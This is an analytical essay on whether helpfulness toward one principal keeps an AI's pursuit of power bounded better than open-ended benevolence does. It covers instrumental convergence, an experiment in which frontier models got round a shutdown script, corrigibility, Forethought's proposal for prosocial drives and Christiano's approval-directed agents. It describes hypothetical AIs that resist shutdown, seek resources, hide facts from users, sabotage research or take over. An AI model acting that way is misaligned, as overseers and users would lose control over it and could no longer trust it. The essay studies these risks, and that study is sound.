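# Whether helpfulness toward a principal stays bounded where open-ended benevolence does not

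## What it would mean for help to stay bounded

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people want them to pursue. Much of the work is technical, but the field also has to decide which aims to give a system. One option is helpfulness, a motive to serve a particular person or body (the AI's principal). Another is benevolence, a motive to promote the good of people in general, whoever gives the instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar distinction. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, but it doesn't take instructions from them.

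An old fear about very capable AI is that a system aiming at some large future good may seek money, influence and freedom from interruption because they serve its aim, and may remake the world against the wishes of the people in it. Some researchers hope that a system which only helps its principal would have no reason to do this. Whether they are right depends on what limits such a system's actions, whether that limit holds as the system grows more capable, and whether a benevolent system could have the same limit.

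### One hotel booking, several targets

Alice asks an AI assistant to book her a hotel for a conference. What counts as helping her depends on what the assistant aims at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For Alice the main ones are her instruction (what she said), her intention (what she meant by it) and her interest (what would be good for her, or what she would want on reflection).

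Taken literally, a request to book a hotel room for an event leaves almost everything open. A room forty miles from the venue would satisfy it, and so would the presidential suite. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, which was not what he wanted. An assistant that follows instructions this literally is a poor one, but its task is bounded, because it has nothing left to do once the booking is confirmed.

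Alice meant a room near the venue, for the right nights, at a price her employer will pay. To work that out, the assistant needs to know a good deal about conferences, employers and Alice, and it may have to ask her a question. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may like several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. Alice's task has grown, and a somewhat larger budget would now buy a somewhat better room. But neither a fortune nor influence over the city's hoteliers would be of much use to the assistant, and its job is over once Alice has a suitable room.

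Suppose the assistant infers what Alice wants from her behaviour rather than her words. She always books the cheapest room, but she may do so because she enjoys thrift or because she dreads her finance department. Gabriel points to a general difficulty that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call degeneracy, which is that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. The assistant therefore needs its own theory of what Alice wants, and this could easily lead it to ask what she would choose if she were better informed.

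If the assistant booking Alice's hotel aimed at her interests as a whole, the booking would be only a small part of its task. She sleeps badly, so a quieter, more expensive hotel would be better. The conference may also be a waste of her week, and the job that sends her there may be wrong for her. Money would help the assistant because it buys her health care and free time. Influence over her employer would help too, as would staying switched on, since an assistant that Alice switches off on Tuesday cannot look after her on Wednesday. If the assistant aimed at everyone's good, its task would be broader still. The last room near the venue might do more good for a delegate who uses a wheelchair, and the price of the trip might do more as a donation. Alice's request would become one piece of evidence about one person among billions, and the assistant would never run out of uses for more money.

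The jump to open-ended help therefore comes with the shift from serving a person's intentions to serving their interests, before help extends from one person to everybody. The jump is not inevitable, because interests can limit what an AI does without becoming a goal for it to advance. Gabriel proposes, as a rough boundary condition, that AI should not act to the detriment of human interests, and a rule against harming Alice does not require anyone to look for ways to improve her life. Benevolence also does not have to mean maximizing the total good. Gabriel prefers alignment with moral principles, which can include rights and can leave people free to act as they wish so long as they harm no one else.

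In practice, developers combine different targets for helpfulness. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to consider a principal's immediate desires, final goals and unspoken standards, and also to respect their autonomy and attend to their long-term wellbeing. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

### Why power starts to pay

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits it chiefly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and suggests that most of the instrumental goals usually listed (survival, resources, information, better cognition, keeping one's options open) are forms of power.

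The argument depends on several conditions, most of which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists in the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* The agent must care, at least a little, about causing some outcome in the world; if it cares only about answering politely, it has no outcome that power would help it bring about. It must choose its actions by searching over plans, follow through on the plan it picks, and understand the world well enough to notice plans that involve gaining power. It also needs enough time to carry out such a plan. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be, while an agent helping a company grow over five years has plenty.

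There must also be something left to gain. A goal is open-ended if more resources, time or influence would always serve it better, and it is easy to write such a goal by accident. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. An agent that is never certain of the result maximizes its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. At 99.9% it can still gain a tenth of a percentage point, so the broom keeps fetching water in case of a leak. An assistant with the same structure would keep working on Alice's booking indefinitely, even though its target came from her intention and had a clear end. It would book a second room as a backup, then a third, ring the reception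 desk every hour, and count her ability to cancel as a risk.

An agent can have a reason to seek power and still not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often treated as one: that power would help with many goals, that agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Carlsmith allows for the same point by comparing the AI's options overall. That comparison depends on how good the AI's legitimate option already is, how much it wants what the power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad it would be to try and fail.

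That comparison depends on how capable the agent is. Using an abstract model of agents that maximize expected utility, Tarsney finds that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but has limited predictive value, because in many situations no notion of power can rank all of an agent's options without knowledge of its goals. The thesis has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An assistant with a browser and a company credit card is far from having such a chance, though a much more capable successor might not be.

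### The dispute over shutdown

Shutdown is the interruption that has drawn the most attention, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the standard argument about it. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goals by preserving itself. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation and so to avoid shutdown.

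He disputes that the second step follows from the first. An agent can have many goals at once, and self-preservation may serve one while damaging another, such as respecting what people want. We can't infer what the agent will do without assumptions about which goals it has and how much weight each carries. He also thinks the conclusion is too weak to support the case for existential risk. Anyone arguing for existential risk has to show that agents would resist shutdown in the situations where their actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and a catastrophe would be terrible for many goals.

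The second complaint matters less for Alice, whose assistant has gone wrong as soon as it stops her cancelling a room. The first is central to her case, but it offers only conditional reassurance. The agent accepts shutdown if regard for people's wishes is among its goals and has enough weight. Either helpfulness or benevolence could include that regard, so the complaint doesn't favour helpfulness.

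Thorstad also responds to experimental evidence that models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding a line to the prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad replies that this was one study of one harmless task, that the remaining resistance came mostly from one model, and that in later tests by researchers at Google DeepMind the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to shut down.

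Thorstad also disputes two formal results. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if its shutdown button stays unpressed will act to stop anyone pressing it. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when asked. The request changes what the dog prefers. A request could also change what an AI prefers, both because it is evidence that something is wrong and because it expresses a wish the AI cares about. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar derived shutdown avoidance in new situations by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible for current models, which apply what they learn to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino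 one.

Thorstad's last point is that safety can reduce performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes a motive for resisting shutdown. In a small grid world with coins to collect, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many more coins the long one offers. It therefore sometimes collects fewer coins than it could, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. Limiting what an assistant cares about can likewise make it worse at its job.

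### Four limits, and how they come apart

A motive to help can be bounded in at least four ways. It can be limited to certain people, such as Alice but not the other delegates. It can cover a limited period, perhaps only until the end of her stay. It can have a point of completion, which for a booking is when she has a suitable room. It can also be limited by who judges success. If Alice does, a room she likes is a good room, whatever the assistant estimates about her sleep.

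A motive can have one of these limits and lack another. An assistant devoted to Alice's lifelong interests serves one person but has no finishing point. Soares's broom has a task with an obvious end but overshoots it. A benevolent system that looked only an hour ahead would serve everyone but have little reason to build an empire. An AI loyal to one principal also takes on that principal's ambitions. If the principal is a company that wants to grow forever, limiting whom the AI serves does very little by itself to keep its help bounded.

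Some of the limits are also hard to write down. *Corrigibility*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI ordered to paint all cars pink. It should do that without converting Jupiter into a computer to plan the work, and without leaving the painting machines out of control afterwards. A short horizon also leaves a gap, because an agent that cares only about today has no reason to prefer a helper program that books one room and stops over one that books a room today and every day after. It may well build the second. If the assistant aims for a favourable verdict from Alice, it can gain by not mentioning the motorway outside the window.

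### Narrow and broad corrigibility

Alice's right to judge is of little use if the assistant can prevent her from acting on her judgement. Corrigibility protects her ability to act on it. In the narrow sense, a corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown and does not interfere with either, so the assistant stops when Alice tells it to. In the broad sense, it helps its principal notice mistakes in how it works, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep effective control. For example, the assistant tells Alice, without being asked, that the room becomes non-refundable on Thursday.

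More help is not automatically safer. *Corrigibility* leaves active assistance out of its primary definition because people might prefer a system that is passive about its own shutdown to one that tries to help with it. Active assistance also gives the system an outcome to promote, as open-ended benevolence does. "Alice is informed and in charge" is a state of the world, and the system might secure it better with more resources.

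People in the field use "corrigibility" for a range of dispositions, which differ in how much a good outcome depends on the AI rather than its operator. It depends least on the AI in "sponge" corrigibility, where a system follows orders because it is not very smart and its training pushed it that way. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, for example, did what a user asked and then stopped. A myopic or bounded system may be smart, but it does not think about the parts of the world where it would find ways to resist correction. If its "taskishness" is reflectively stable, it also makes sure that any successor it builds remains correctable. A deeply corrigible system acts as if it were incomplete and might contain errors that others need to fix. If it found that its code would lead it to fill the universe with paperclips, or to create a flourishing utopia, it would repair the fault or shut itself down,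 because nobody asked for either.

When corrigibility is a by-product of good values, it depends mostly on the AI. People want the system to be correctable and it is unsure what else they want, so it asks questions, avoids large changes and stops when told. *Corrigibility* describes how this can fail, using the example of an agent that aims at human happiness but has narrowed its guesses about happiness to two drugs, an opiate and a stimulant. When people resist the opiate, the agent learns from their resistance and switches to the stimulant. It is uncertain and responds to evidence, but it still resists when its programmers try to turn it off.

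### The claim and the worry

The case for helpfulness starts from the fact that people generally want to stay in control of their own affairs. Alice wants a hotel room, but she also wants to decide for herself where she works and how she lives. An assistant that helps her has to respect both wishes, so it will not take over her life for her own good, and a far more capable assistant would have the same reason not to. Paul Christiano's "act-based agent", which follows its overseer's short-term preferences about what it does, is one attempt to build on this. An AI that aims at everyone's good may also care about people's wish for control, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh any one person's refusal.

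Helpfulness may not stay bounded, because good help depends on inference. Alice's words don't fully specify what she wants, so the assistant must estimate it. If it then acts to satisfy that estimate as fully as possible, it is again maximizing a quantity. Her wish to stay in charge becomes one term in the estimate, and other terms can outweigh it. Such an assistant has reason to ask her only while it expects to learn something from the answer. As it grows more capable, its estimate improves, so it has less reason to ask, and it has more ways to act without her.

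## Forethought's proposal for AI that acts for the public good

The case for helpfulness depends partly on the claim that an AI aiming at everyone's good would never have a reason to stop. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether human benevolence has to be open-ended in this way. In the 2026 essay *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that an AI's benevolence need not be.

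### Singer's pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more to the refugees then dying in East Bengal. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a child's life. Singer thinks this duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help, so the same reasoning applies to a stranger ten thousand miles away.

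It is hard to say where giving should stop. Singer argues that even if £5 from everyone would be enough to feed and house the refugees, each of us owes more than £5, because most people won't give their share and a larger gift will prevent more suffering. The same reasoning applies to each further £5. The version of the principle he prefers requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them living much like the refugees. He accepts that, as things stand, we ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind.

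Under Singer's principle, a person may stop helping when doing more would require too great a sacrifice, or when there is nothing bad left that they could prevent. Singer also allows that people who exhaust themselves will do less good. These limits would do little to restrain an AI. It doesn't tire, it has no family to feed, and if it has no welfare of its own, it has very little to sacrifice. It is also unlikely to run out of bad things to prevent. Doing something wrong in itself also counts as a sacrifice under the principle, which would rule out some ways of helping. How many it rules out depends on a fuller moral theory, which Singer deliberately leaves to his readers.

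Many philosophers think a morality this strict asks too much. Saving one child is a small demand, but a person who came across another pond every few minutes would have no time for a life of their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Thomas Hurka separates this demandingness objection from the complaint that some theories permit too much. If the right act is always the one with the best results, it is permissible to kill one person to save two. W. D. Ross's theory avoids that problem but is still demanding. It includes duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but requires us to do as much good as we can whenever none of these duties is at stake.

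People who fear a benevolent AI usually worry about what it will do to everyone else, not that it will have to work too hard. This is closer to the objection that a moral theory permits too much. Most replies to the demandingness objection are meant to ease the burden on the agent, and it isn't obvious that they would protect anyone else.

### Room for a life of one's own

Immanuel Kant treated beneficence as an imperfect duty, which mainly requires a person to adopt the good of others as an end and leaves them some latitude about when and how far to act on it. Someone who helps nobody on Monday hasn't failed in this duty if they do a reasonable amount over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurka objects that this latitude doesn't depend on how much a person must sacrifice to help. A person can be excused from pressing a button that would help someone and require no sacrifice,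 but can still be required to make a large sacrifice if that is what doing even a reasonable amount of good takes. Some defenders of imperfect duties reply that a person who won't press the button hasn't really adopted the end. But then the excuse for not helping depends on how much helping would burden the person, and an AI would seldom have that excuse.

In its original form, though, the latitude carries over to AI quite well, because it doesn't require the agent to have a life of its own. An assistant could count other people's good among its ends and act on it occasionally, while passing up many chances to do more. Not pressing the button looks like a fault in a person, but it may be acceptable in an AI, since people may not want it pressing every button it finds. However, latitude only permits an agent to do less, so an AI that was eager to do more still could.

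Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets people give their own interests more weight than an impartial standpoint would give them. Shelly Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) restates the rule more clearly, using a multiplier, M. People may do what suits them instead of what is best overall if the loss to others is no more than M times their own gain. Suppose M is 10 and Alice would gain 3 units of wellbeing from an evening at home. She may stay at home if volunteering would have done others 30 units of good, but not if it would have done them 40.

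An AI in her place with no projects of its own would gain nothing from the evening off, so counting that gain ten times over makes no difference. It has to volunteer whenever that does anybody any good at all. Scheffler's justification doesn't carry over either. He bases the prerogative on the fact that people have their own point of view, from which they care about their projects out of proportion to the value those projects have for the world. An AI with few projects has little of that independence to respect. If AIs came to care about projects of their own, the argument might apply to them, but it would then permit them to pursue those projects even when that was somewhat worse for us.

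Even in people, the prerogative doesn't restrain benevolence. Scheffler says explicitly that someone whose project is simply to bring about the best state of affairs may do so. To forbid this, a theory would need what he calls agent-centred restrictions, such as a ban on murdering one person even to prevent five other murders, and he finds these much harder to justify.

One could instead apply the prerogative to the AI's principal, so that the assistant gives Alice's interests ten times their normal weight. That would give it a reason to book her hotel even when the money might do more good as a donation. But Kagan points out that the multiplier applies equally to losses the agent causes and losses it allows. Most of us think we needn't spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but any multiplier large enough to excuse us would also let us kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. (Scheffler later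 revised the prerogative to meet this objection.) Similarly, an assistant constrained only by a multiplier might cancel another delegate's booking to get Alice a room. Favoring Alice limits whom the assistant serves, but protecting the other delegates requires a separate rule against harming them.

### What Forethought proposes

Forethought's proposal has more in common with an imperfect duty than with Singer's principle. Forethought wants AI systems to have "proactive prosocial drives", meaning dispositions to benefit people other than the user, even if that makes the AI slightly less helpful to the user. Refusing to do something harmful doesn't count, because these drives must lead the AI to do something useful. Forethought also rules out an AI that is ultimately pursuing some conception of the good in everything it does. The AI should sometimes act for the public good, as a decent person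 does in the course of a job.

The essay opens with a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash although it will delay him, and a delivery driver who knocks on the door of an elderly resident who hasn't collected their post for days. In the essay's examples from office work, a government contractor warns that a design flaw could endanger the public. A city planner working on a housing development points out the risk of flooding and suggests better drainage, though nobody asked. A financial adviser mentions that a client could leave money to charity, and explains the tax implications.

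The contractor, the planner and the adviser only speak up, and the people they work for can ignore them. The lorry driver acts on his own judgement and uses his employer's time. This difference matters for AI because an AI that speaks up leaves its principal in charge, but one that acts without asking may not. The same public spirit could lead such an AI to report its user to the police.

Forethought expects the benefits to be very large, because AI systems will eventually run research organisations, shape political strategy, build robot armies and design institutions. If they tended to notice public risks throughout that work, they could reduce the danger of wars, biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power. Forethought also gives two reasons it considers weaker. The first is that an AI trained only to be helpful might take on the character of a sociopath, since few other characters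 in its training text lack all concern for society, and might later conclude that it doesn't care about humanity. The second is that an AI that cares about solving alignment might do better research on it, though Forethought admits it has no strong evidence for this.

Such drives would give AI companies influence over everyone who uses their products. A company could train its AI to promote the company's own values, or to steer public opinion on regulation. Forethought responds that the drives should be uncontroversial and that companies should be open about them. For example, an AI shouldn't take opportunities to expand or restrict access to abortion, because many people would see either as harmful. A commenter on the essay objected that every social drive is controversial. That seems too strong, although even better drainage might be controversial to the developer who has to pay for it.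 Requiring broad agreement would itself limit the AI's benevolence, because it would exclude many of the causes for which an ambitious AI might want power.

### Would public spirit lead to a takeover?

A more serious worry is that the drives could make an AI takeover more likely. They refer to outcomes such as human flourishing, security or democracy, and an AI that cares about those outcomes might seize power to achieve them or some distorted version of them.

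Forethought's main reply is that developers should train virtues, rules and simple heuristics into an AI instead of goals. Controlling the planning department would help an AI whose goal is to minimize flood deaths, whereas an AI that follows the rule "proactively flag large risks" is finished with a risk once it has flagged it. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the distinction between goals and heuristics isn't clean. Even a heuristic such as "mention cheap opportunities to improve societal outcomes" contains an idea of a better society, and an AI could come to pursue that idea as a goal even if nobody intended it to.

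Heuristics might also conflict with one another and do little good. Forethought doubts this, arguing that cultural evolution has produced a working morality much closer to virtue ethics than to consequentialist calculation, and that calculating consequences often backfires. If someone needs to work out which habits would lead to a good future, humans and separate AI systems can do so, and developers can then train those habits into the AIs that the public uses. But this only moves the reasoning about outcomes elsewhere. The AI systems that recommended the habits would have enormous influence on the future, so it would matter a great deal whether they did anything beyond answering the question.

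Developers can also make the drives depend on context, so that an AI alerts users to high stakes only when the stakes are high. Copies of an AI working in different situations would then have different drives, making them less likely to collude. But such a drive may fail to activate in a situation nobody foresaw. For further protection, developers can rank the drives below corrigibility and rules against deception and lawbreaking, as Anthropic's constitution already does. When Forethought wrote, OpenAI's Model Spec went further and forbade the assistant to adopt benefit to society as a goal of its own. Developers can instead leave the drives out of training and put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Everyone could then read them if the company published the prompt, although the resulting behaviour might be much cruder.

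Forethought's remaining suggestion is to give the drives much less training on long-horizon tasks than helpfulness gets. This assumes that developers will keep training AIs to be helpful over long projects. If long-horizon training makes an AI want power, helpfulness is the likelier source, because it gets most of that training.

Forethought concludes that drives with these limits would bring significant benefits and little additional risk of takeover. This is a judgement, not an experimental result. Another drawback Forethought names is that prosocial drives would make an AI's misbehaviour harder to interpret. Sabotaging alignment research would be clear evidence that something had gone badly wrong in an AI without these drives, but an AI with them may have acted because it believed the research would help someone build AIs with secret loyalties. Forethought would rank the drives below a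 ban on sabotage, so sabotage would still show that the AI was misaligned, though perhaps less severely than an AI that wanted power.

Forethought would also prefer companies to leave the drives out of at least some of the AIs they use internally, because those systems could sabotage the next generation of models. A company would then use a corrigible AI without the drives for its most sensitive work, while still offering the public an AI that has them. So even Forethought prefers an AI without the drives where it thinks misalignment would do the most damage.

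### Motives that work as filters

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith also wants to avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own, though he is defending AIs that follow instructions safely, not public-spirited ones. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world of no value to humans. Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal could lead to a worthless world if an AI pursued it hard enough. But getting the goal exactly right wouldn't prevent a takeover, because an AI with perfect long-term values would have roughly the same reasons to take control as one with bad values. It would only use that control for better things.

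If that is right, an AI could share all our hopes for the future and still take over. Carlsmith therefore wants safety to rest on motives that apply to actions. An agent that is honest in this way rejects a statement because it would be a lie. It isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it may refuse to lie now even if refusing will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An obedient AI would likewise follow an instruction even if doing so led to its shutdown and kept it from following any more. Because it isn't trying to maximize its obedience over time, it has no reason to protect its future.

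Motives like these may also work when they are slightly wrong. Carlsmith compares recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. A roughly correct concept of a cat is enough for the first task, but trying to maximize cat-likeness would exaggerate any error in the concept. He thinks rejecting bids for power is more like recognizing cats. Honesty would rule out some options, and the AI would choose among the rest on other grounds. He offers this as an intuition and allows that an AI with an odd concept of honesty is harder to predict. The intuition also fits Forethought's heuristics. A planning assistant with a slightly wrong concept of flood risk would issue some unnecessary flood warnings, but the error would give it no reason to take over the city.

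Carlsmith also records an objection to relying on such motives. An AI with a long-term goal may respond to rules that stand in its way by looking for the nearest plan they don't forbid. For example, suppose an AI must minimize flood deaths in a city over twenty years and won't lie, break the law or resist shutdown. It could still buy the local newspapers, fund friendly councillors' campaigns where that is legal, and make the water company so dependent on it that nobody would dare to switch it off. Carlsmith says that, under the classic argument for AI risk, even an AI that conforms perfectly to human ideals of virtue would take over, because it would find a suitably virtuous way to do so.

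The goal overrides the rules if they have too little weight, but if they have too much, Carlsmith expects the AI to become so cautious about breaking them that it is much less useful. Part of his answer is to restrict the AI's options, so that its motives have to rule out fewer routes to power. He thinks this is most promising for AIs of intermediate ability. It seems extremely dangerous to him to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power over humans. The protection is likely to weaken as AIs improve, because more capable AIs can find more routes to power.

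The objection applies only if the AI has a goal that gives it a reason to get around its rules. An AI with only heuristics would have no such goal, which is a strength of Forethought's design. But people will want AIs that can carry out long projects, and Carlsmith concedes that some AIs will have to pursue outcomes over years. One of his examples is an instruction to make the user lots of money over the next ten years. He thinks an AI that seeks profit only because it was instructed to may differ from one that wants profit for its own sake. The first would have that aim only while it had those instructions, and many other copies would have different ones. Even so, its principal's instructions would give it a reason to look for gaps in its rules.

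### Whose good, and how much of it

An AI can serve one person or everyone, and in either case it may or may not try to do as much good as possible. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Maximizing | Not maximizing |
|---|---|---|
| One principal's good | An AI makes its owner as much money as it can over ten years. | An assistant books Alice a suitable room and stops. |
| Everyone's good | An AI steers the whole future towards what is best for humanity and accepts no correction. | A planning assistant warns the city about flooding, suggests better drainage and leaves the decision to the city. |

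Whether an AI's use for money and influence stays limited depends mostly on whether it is a maximizer. Alice's assistant serves one person and the planning assistant serves the public, but neither has much use for extra money or influence, while the two maximizers could always use more of both. Serving only one person doesn't make the money-making AI safe. In one respect it is worse than the benevolent maximizer, because losses to everyone except its owner count for nothing unless a rule protects them.

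However, it may be hard to keep an AI from maximizing. Like Soares's broom, the planning assistant could go beyond a modest task if its habit of mentioning floods turned into a goal of preventing them. Alice's assistant could do the same if it began to pursue her interests as a whole. Benevolence can be limited in the same way as helpfulness, but either can become open-ended.

Having a single principal still makes a difference. Alice can decide that the room is good enough and tell the assistant to stop. The public can't do this with the planning assistant, so someone has to decide on the public's behalf which risks the AI should mention and when it has said enough. In Forethought's scheme, the AI company makes most of those decisions when it trains the model, before the model interacts with any of the people they affect.

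## Christiano's act-based agent and the wish to stay in control

Someone who hires an accountant wants correct accounts, but she also wants to see the books when she asks, to hear about trouble before the tax office does, and to be free to hire somebody else. An accountant who kept perfect books but locked her out of them so that she couldn't interfere would be doing the job badly, even if he was sure she was better off.

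The best argument that helpfulness stays bounded rests on the same reasoning. An AI that took control away from its principal would be failing to help, so the limit comes from the motive to help rather than from a separate rule that a clever AI might evade. A planning assistant that serves the public can't rely on this in quite the same way, because one resident's wish to be left alone conflicts with another's wish for a flood wall.

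Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked this idea into a design for AI. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, he writes that he would like AI systems to help him find out whether he built the right AI and fix his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, acquire resources and remain in effective control of them, and make sure that his AI systems go on doing all this. He calls an agent with these properties corrigible, so he is using the word in its broad sense.

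### Arthur and Hugh

An act-based agent follows its overseer's short-term preferences about what it does. Christiano describes the clearest version, the approval-directed agent, in *Approval directed agents*, using a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action Arthur could take next if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

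Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once without watching them, and Arthur can make a decision in a moment by predicting how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought. But Arthur only does what looks good to both of them. If he plays chess, he plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. *Act based agents* describes this as a drawback of all such systems, which have only as much foresight as their user. Christiano thinks this limit is also part of what makes them safe.

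He expects these agents to fail gently. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions only superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a reason to hide the error from him.

### The argument in steps

Christiano's case that such an agent would accept correction can be set out like this:

1. The agent chooses its actions according to its overseer's short-term preferences, as well as it can estimate them.
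2. Those preferences cover the agent's own conduct as well as the task. They include a preference that the agent let the overseer correct it and switch it off.
3. The agent can predict this preference even if it is wrong about much else.
4. It will therefore expect the overseer to object to any action that would block correction, and it won't take that action.
5. If it resists correction anyway, it has misjudged what the overseer wants.

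The first premise makes the large assumption that someone has already built an AI that follows its overseer's preferences. If so, the usual argument about self-preservation no longer applies in its simple form. Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification, and he treated systems with preferences about their own goals as a rather odd exception. Christiano suspects that powerful AIs will normally have such preferences, as people do.

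The argument also gives the agent an unusual reason to switch off, which is that its overseer wants it to. The agent doesn't treat the button press as evidence about what is good, and its designers don't have to balance its incentives to make it indifferent to being stopped. This matters for the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that defers only out of uncertainty stops deferring once it has learned enough. Arthur could know Hugh's mind perfectly and still switch off when Hugh wants him to. Christiano also suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes approve of Arthur consulting him even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows it.

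However, Christiano claims only that the agent will be corrigible if we want it to be. If an overseer finds questions annoying and would rather not be informed, the agent won't inform him.

### How easy is the wish for control to predict?

Christiano argues that an agent needs only a rough model of people to know that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button and that they don't want it to lie to them. If an agent is considering a plan because it would mislead its principal, it already knows enough to predict that the principal would object. Recognizing that a plan is deceptive also takes much less skill than inventing it. An AI should get better at predicting such objections as it becomes more capable, so this limit on its behavior should become firmer, whereas restricting an AI's options works less well the more options it can find.

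Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this idea of what is "easy" is anthropocentric. Christiano replied in *Corrigibility* that predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easy compared with devising such a plan, and that weaker systems will provide plenty of evidence long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Persuasion is a much harder case than the off button, as Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). People's goals are partly unsettled, and even true information can change them, so it is difficult to separate counsel from manipulation. Suppose Alice's assistant tells her, truthfully, that most people in her job burn out within five years, and she resigns. The assistant may have informed her or steered her. Byrnes thinks we usually decide such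 cases by asking whether the person chose of their own free will. An AI that could trace the causes of everything Alice decides would have trouble applying that test, so understanding her better might make it harder for the AI to respect her wish to stay in control of her own choices.

Arthur doesn't need a definition of manipulation, because he can predict what Hugh would call manipulative. Byrnes considers this approach too, but he worries that human judgement can change over time, and that an AI which also cares about some future outcome might gradually shift that judgement to suit the outcome.

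### The basin of attraction

Christiano's argument also has to hold if developers make mistakes in building the agent. He thinks it can, because a roughly corrigible agent will help make itself more corrigible.

Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an AI that has learned a distorted version of Hugh's values would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share *Hugh's* preferences. It may understand them poorly, but it knows that Hugh would want it to understand them better, so it helps him find the errors. Christiano calls corrigibility a broad basin of attraction because many different starting points lead to the same acceptable outcome. As AI systems design their own successors, small errors would tend to be corrected instead of growing. He grants that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of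 the basin, and that designers have to make those changes unlikely.

Corrigibility that rests on shared long-term values has no such tolerance. An assistant might want Alice to have a good life and let her correct it only because her corrections usually help with that. Suppose it gives her health slightly more weight than she would, even on reflection. If she tries to change the weighting, the assistant has a reason to stop her, because the change would make her life a little worse by its standards, and so a small disagreement is enough to make them adversaries. Christiano expects the same trouble with an AI that infers its overseer's values in order to pursue them, because its model of the overseer will inevitably be somewhat wrong.

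This seems to me the strongest argument for the act-based design over open-ended benevolence, but it isn't an argument against every kind of benevolence.

A benevolent AI might also want people to correct its idea of the good, if it took their considered judgement as the standard. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, raises a similar possibility in the 2022 essay *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. The divergence is dangerous when an AI treats its current estimate of the good as final, whether for one person or for everyone.

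In a postscript, Christiano reports a further objection from Yudkowsky. An AI might learn corrigibility from a few examples and behave well while it is less intelligent than people, but a more intelligent version could reconsider the principle and draw extreme conclusions from it. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it were simple enough for people to formalize and check. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, so the agent wouldn't hold it as a principle to reconsider. He concedes that anything an agent learns can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against this.

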